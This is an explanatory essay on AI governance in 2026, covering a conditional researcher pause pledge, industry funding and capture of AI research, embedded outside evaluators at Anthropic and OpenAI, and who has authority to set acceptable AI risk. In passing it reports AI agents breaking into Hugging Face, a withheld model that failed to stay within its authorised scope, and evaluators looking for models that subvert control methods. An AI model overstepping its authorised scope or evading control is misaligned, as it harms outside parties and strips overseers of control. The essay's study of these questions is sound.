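*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a way for researchers to pause together. Each would sign a pledge to stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* people at every frontier AI company also sign. Until then, they would keep working as usual. Some crowdfunding sites work in the same way, charging donors only when a project reaches its target.

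People who signed could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or stay at work and do only safety research. A secure website would verify where they worked and keep their names secret unless the condition was met. It would publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies, so that people could see when the condition was close to being met and save some money. The author took the idea from the biologists who gave up work on mirror life, and wanted to start with a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge would attract enough people.

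The pledge helps people who fear acting alone, but it works less well for those who would like everyone else to stop while they continue. There may be quite a few such people at companies about to sell shares to the public. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as more than a thousand employees did, is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several months' pay and perhaps a job. American law protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions, but it may not protect a stoppage over dangers to the public.

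Many researchers could lose their visas as well as their income. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Those on a common type of work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. A fund to replace lost wages would help people pay their mortgages, but it wouldn't help them keep their visas. Widder and colleagues found the same visa problem among ordinary software engineers.

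The condition itself is also hard to set. Suppose *N* is 50 and the website shows 125 signatures at one company, 98 at another and 27 at a third. Then 250 people are ready to stop, but the pledge does not take effect because it depends on the company with the fewest signatures. If *N* is only 20, the pledge takes effect sooner, but in the example above twenty people delayed a project by less than a week. The proposed list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose researchers may face trouble with the Chinese government as well as their employer. Leaving out these two companies would make the pledge much easier to trigger, but some Americans might then refuse to sign because they would be stopping while Chinese companies continued.

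Secrecy is also a problem, because the website has to check that each person works at OpenAI or Google, and the author admits that any way of confirming a work email address carries some risk that the employer will find out. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, fewer people may want to take that risk. An employer, or anyone else who wanted the pledge to fail, might also try to add false names.

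The author could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who would. One commenter doubted it would work, because progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. He also estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff to take part too. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that "the window for researchers to have a major impact may be closing". Once AI systems can do most of the research, a company could replace a hundred engineers in much less than six weeks.

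## Can people with a stake in AI be trusted to lead, and who gave them the authority?

An AI researcher who owns shares in her employer has a financial motive to believe that its models are safe enough to sell. If she leaves the company, gives the shares away and lives on her savings, her opinion of the risks becomes easier to trust, but nobody has elected or appointed her to decide which risks other people must take.

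Critics of the idea that computer scientists should lead often treat conflict of interest and lack of authority as one problem. Many computer scientists depend on the companies they would have to restrain. Independent funding might reduce that conflict, but even scientists with no such ties would still need some right to decide on everyone else's behalf.

### Who pays for AI research

Professors look more independent than company employees, but many of them have taken company money too. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School published "The Grey Hoodie Project", which compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched for the funding sources of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could trace, 77 (52%) had received money directly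 from a large technology company. When they also counted support during graduate study and past jobs at such companies, the share rose to 84%. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 had at least one of these ties.

These figures show how many professors have had dealings with the industry, but not whether the dealings changed what they wrote. The wider definition even includes people who once worked at one of the companies and took no money from it afterwards. There is better evidence from medicine that money influences research. In 2017 a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, found that studies sponsored by the makers of a drug or device were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. The usual measures of a study's quality did not explain the difference. The figure may be different for AI, but it would be surprising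 if money influenced medical researchers and not computer scientists.

Companies also influence AI research without paying professors, because they own most of what researchers need. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 21% of new PhDs who specialised in AI took industry jobs in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. They also found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when company models were on average 29 times the size of university models.

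Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which counts a broader group of "notable" models, attributed nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers than industry did. But a professor who wants to know how the newest systems behave usually has to ask a company for access.

### Capture and ethics programmes

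Capture occurs when a field's research or advice bends towards the interests of those who fund it or employ its researchers. Meredith Whittaker helped to organise staff protests at Google in 2018 and later became president of the messaging service Signal. In "The Steep Cost of Capture", a 2021 article in an ACM magazine, she argued that the AI boom of the 2010s came mostly from applying old techniques to new supplies of data and computing power, which a few companies had accumulated through their existing businesses. Researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems therefore needed those companies' help. This gave them reason to choose questions that suited the companies' resources and to be careful about criticising the companies. Whittaker compared this with American science's dependence on military money during the Cold War.

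Whittaker expected even public remedies to strengthen the companies. A federal commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had recommended a national computing service for researchers. Whittaker predicted that the service would end up renting its machines from the same few firms. When the government began a pilot in 2024, Nvidia contributed $30 million worth of computing and other help, and Microsoft $20 million. These contributions give academics another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

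Her argument is weaker for research that costs little, such as testing whether a chatbot flatters people or gives different advice to men and women, which anyone with a subscription can do. Capture is more serious for questions that only insiders can study, such as what a model does during training. Most questions about loss of control are of this kind.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab, argued in 2019 that technology firms promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint about an expert group that advised the European Commission, in which he counted four ethicists among 52 members. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, but said that the phrase disappeared after objections from industry and that the published guidelines mentioned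 only "critical concerns".

Europe did eventually pass a law, the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI. The guidelines may have helped bring it about, and nobody can know whether a law would have come sooner without them. How companies act while a law is being written is better evidence. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not in itself count as high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine published in 2023. By then, Sam Altman was touring the world's capitals to call for regulation. He may have wanted some rules and opposed others, as businesses often do, but a legislator would have been wrong to take his public statements as neutral advice.

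### Can researchers criticise their employers?

Some company researchers have published findings that embarrassed their employers. In 2021 a team at Twitter reported that the algorithm ranking people's timelines amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it studied. Elon Musk bought Twitter a year later and dismissed most of the group that did such work. Facebook did not publish its internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and the public learned of it because an employee, Frances Haugen, copied the documents. So researchers in industry can criticize it honestly, but their ability to do so depends on the company's owner.

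Disclosure rules are the easiest remedy. The Abdallas wanted professors to list their funders online, and NeurIPS has required authors to declare their funding since 2020. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Telling a parliamentary committee that a witness owns shares in an AI company may therefore do little good unless the committee also hears from someone who doesn't.

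Independent funding does more to reduce conflicts of interest. A public body can pay its own scientists to test models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. But funding doesn't guarantee access to a company's private models, so independent testing depends heavily on whether companies allow it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems. These evaluators could watch a model during training, in cases where testing the finished product would be too late.

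Anthropic moved first, in mid-October, when it gave office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors to six people from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

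Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but a group of evaluators published a letter arguing that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

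METR's November report on Anthropic shows what good access can achieve and what its limits are. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly helped human researchers do their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff with the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

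METR also disagreed with its host. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. A captured evaluator would probably not have published that while the company was preparing to go public.

But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. His defence, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that details of what speeds up research are commercially valuable and would help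 other developers go faster too. He may well be right, but secrecy also conflicts with outside checking for drugs and aircraft, where a regulator sees the secret material and has a legal duty to keep it secret. McCandlish also wrote that METR's investigation began well before the September promise and was separate from it, so it can't count as the promise's first result.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four organisations that study the behaviour of AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary a good deal, as these examples from the two companies show.

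| Evaluator and company | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff, for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
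| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods people use to control them. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and they can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. According to NPR, none of the four groups can read OpenAI's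 internal messages.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more critical, and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

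OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also promised Transluce a fuller assessment in early 2027. So by late November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started to act on Altman's promise but had not kept it. Both companies still chose their own evaluators and could stop inviting them back. Changing that would probably take a law, as it has with other kinds of audit.

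### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

If these problems disappeared and computer scientists with no ties to any company could see everything, they might find that an AI agent goes beyond its instructions in one task out of every 10,000. At 10 million tasks a day, that would happen about 1,000 times a day. Most of these cases would be harmless, but the scientists might expect one a month to shut down part of a hospital or empty somebody's bank account. They might also know of a safeguard that would prevent half of the accidents but make the agent refuse a tenth of its legitimate tasks.

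Should the company release the agent, release it with the safeguard, or keep it back? The argument that computer scientists have no special right to answer is short:

1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much the benefits and harms matter, and on who receives which.
2. Knowing how an AI system works doesn't tell anyone how much those benefits and harms matter.
3. Therefore, technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to decide which risks other people must accept.

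The philosopher David Estlund has a good reply to experts who overlook this: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her patient what an operation would do, but she still needs his consent. Unlike the patient, the people at risk from AI can't each give or refuse consent, because a bank may use the agent whether or not a customer agrees. They therefore need some way to decide together.

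One objection is that experts can't keep values out of their work. Heather Douglas has argued that a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on which mistake would be worse. METR and Anthropic's disagreement about the early warning threshold is an example. Someone who fears a missed warning will declare the threshold crossed on weaker evidence than someone who fears a false alarm. Douglas is right, and deciding which mistake is worse isn't a technical matter. But this is a reason to have scientists explain such choices and let others challenge them.

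Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, thinks that technologists tend to hide these choices from themselves. In his 2021 paper "The Contestation of Tech Ethics", he argued that tech ethics is vague and unenforced, focuses on individual engineers and product design, and gives way to companies' commercial aims. As a result, people discuss how to build a system well when they should also be discussing whether anyone should build it and who should profit. For example, a team might work to make software that predicts reoffending equally accurate for Black and white defendants. They could succeed without ever asking whether a court should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, which legislators can consider but engineers reviewing a design usually can't.

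This criticism applies more to some of the five near-term risks in the 2015 column than to others. Almost everyone would call a bug in a surgical robot a fault, and the public loses nothing if engineers treat it as a technical problem. The column's economic questions cannot be treated that way, as Dietterich and Horvitz admitted when they sent readers to other disciplines. Green would presumably add that economists have no more right than computer scientists to decide how a country should share its income.

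### Computer scientists and the public want different things

The question of authority would matter less if computer scientists wanted roughly what everyone else wants. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 76 people who research or develop AI with those of 212 members of the public. Of the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. The gap was smaller for AI's future effect, at 77% and 51%. Given a list of areas that included health care and education, 56% of the public and 21% of the practitioners found none where AI did more good than harm.

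The groups also disagreed about whether companies should train models on copyrighted work without the owner's explicit consent. Only 4% of the public were in favour, compared with 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest here, because easier access to data helps their careers.

Loakman and Lin's sample was small and far from random. They recruited people through email lists, social media and a website where users fill in one another's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. They answered in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. But the Pew Research Center found a gap in the same direction when it surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. In its 2025 report, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20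 years, compared with 17% of the public. More than half of both groups worried that government regulation would not go far enough.

Practitioners also disagree among themselves. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers were closer to the public, and even more likely to insist on explicit permission. This suggests that an AI researcher's views depend on her employer as well as her training.

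Some of the gap may come from who works in the field. According to a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences and Black people made up 2.5% of Google's workforce. Those figures have probably improved somewhat since. More recent figures show a geographical imbalance that is at least as large. Most of the world's people live in countries that produced no notable AI models in 2024. American organisations produced 40 that year, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to the AI Index for 2025.

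A more varied profession would notice more problems. Someone who has been refused a loan because of her address may think to test whether lending software does the same to others. But she would not have a mandate from other people like her, because they never chose her. Recruiting more widely makes the profession better informed without giving it the right to decide.

### Legislatures, citizens' assemblies and coalitions

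Legislatures have the most obvious claim to decide, because voters can remove their members. They can also give other bodies powers that no invited evaluator has. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro, described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private.

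But leaving decisions about AI to legislators doesn't remove conflicts of interest, because people with a stake in AI also fund political campaigns. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Citizens' assemblies are harder to corrupt with money, because nobody knows in advance who the members will be. Organisers choose people by lot, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and give them time to question experts and discuss recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved the constitutional change that followed. Belgium held an assembly on AI in 2024, in which 60 people met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for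 the European Union.

An assembly chosen by lot has no mandate either. In Ireland the final decision belonged to the voters, because the constitution requires a referendum on every amendment. An assembly also takes months, which is too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model next week. It could help set general rules, such as how much risk to hospitals the public will accept in return for useful agents.

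Organised groups can speak for people who will live with the results. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include groups that had little in common before. Among them are the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the main American federation of trade unions), the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it.

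Actors and teachers have a stake in AI too, since it may take their work. The harm they could suffer gives them a claim to be heard, even if their interest is obvious, whereas people who profit from a risk have a reason to play it down, so others should check what they report. Unions are also at least partly answerable to their members, who can vote out their leaders. But many of the declaration's supporters are campaign groups without a large membership, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The coalition is broader than any list of scientists, but it still can't claim to speak for the public as a whole.

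### The model that OpenAI kept back

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was an alarming fault two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Abandoning the release cost the company sales, and anyone who wants computer scientists to lead on safety might reasonably see the decision as a success.

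The objection about authority still applies to OpenAI's decision. The 2023 pause letter said that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions of this kind. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he complained that a private company should not be able to launch such a gamble. On their view, OpenAI made a good decision in a bad way, because its managers judged their own tests by their own standard and the public learned about it afterwards from a newspaper.

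OpenAI could answer that it needs nobody's permission to keep a product off the market, just as a restaurant can stop serving oysters it has doubts about. This is a good answer for withholding a model, which exposes nobody to a new danger, although it may deprive some people of a useful tool. A company therefore needs much less authority to withhold a model than to release one.

But the same managers could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without any American regulator's approval. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who live at the mercy of a powerful person are not free, even if that person is kind. People who depend on a company's caution are in a similar position. They were lucky in September, because a different chief executive, or the same one with a rival a week ahead, might have released the model.

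The decision also covered only the public release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale, so keeping a model inside a company doesn't necessarily stop it from affecting people outside. An authority that could only approve or forbid sales would have had no power over the models involved in the summer's most serious incident.

### Advising and deciding

A public authority would still need computer scientists to interpret test results. Few legislators could say whether a model that acted outside its authorised scope in one test out of 200 is dangerous or merely error-prone. Those who want computer scientists to lead can fairly argue that experts will have a large influence on decisions even if someone else formally makes them.

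But advising is a different job from deciding, and those who decide can reject the advice. In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a panel of outside experts about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main question was whether a particular trial was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. Three panel members resigned, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

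The FDA seems to have made a mistake, but that doesn't mean the panel should have made the decision. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. Because the panel had voted in public, everyone could see that the FDA had gone against its advice. The government's health insurance programme for older people then restricted payment for the drug, and Congress could question the agency. Some patients had wanted the drug despite its doubtful benefits, since they had little time and no good alternative. A neurologist doesn't know better than those patients how much risk to accept for how much hope. If the panel had made the decision itself, they would have had nobody to appeal to.

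For GPT-6.1 Astra, an adviser would report how often the model exceeded its instructions, what happened in the worst cases, and whether more training was likely to help. The authority would decide whether to expose the public to that risk, and would have to give reasons. Voters and journalists could find out if it ignored the advice.

Advisers can still take over a decision by choosing which options to mention. An official who is told only that a company could release a model now or in three months may never ask whether it should build the next one. Governments can guard against this by employing their own scientists, taking advice from people with different employers and publishing the advice they get. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids part of the problem by not recommending policies, though its authors still choose which risks to cover. Conflicts of interest matter most in the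 choice of options, because an official who can't check the advice has to rely on the adviser's honesty.

Some decisions can't wait for an official. An engineer who sees an agent attacking another company's servers should shut it down at once, even in the middle of an expensive training run, just as a train driver who sees something on the line brakes without asking permission. Once the agent has stopped, there is time to ask someone else whether and when it may run again.
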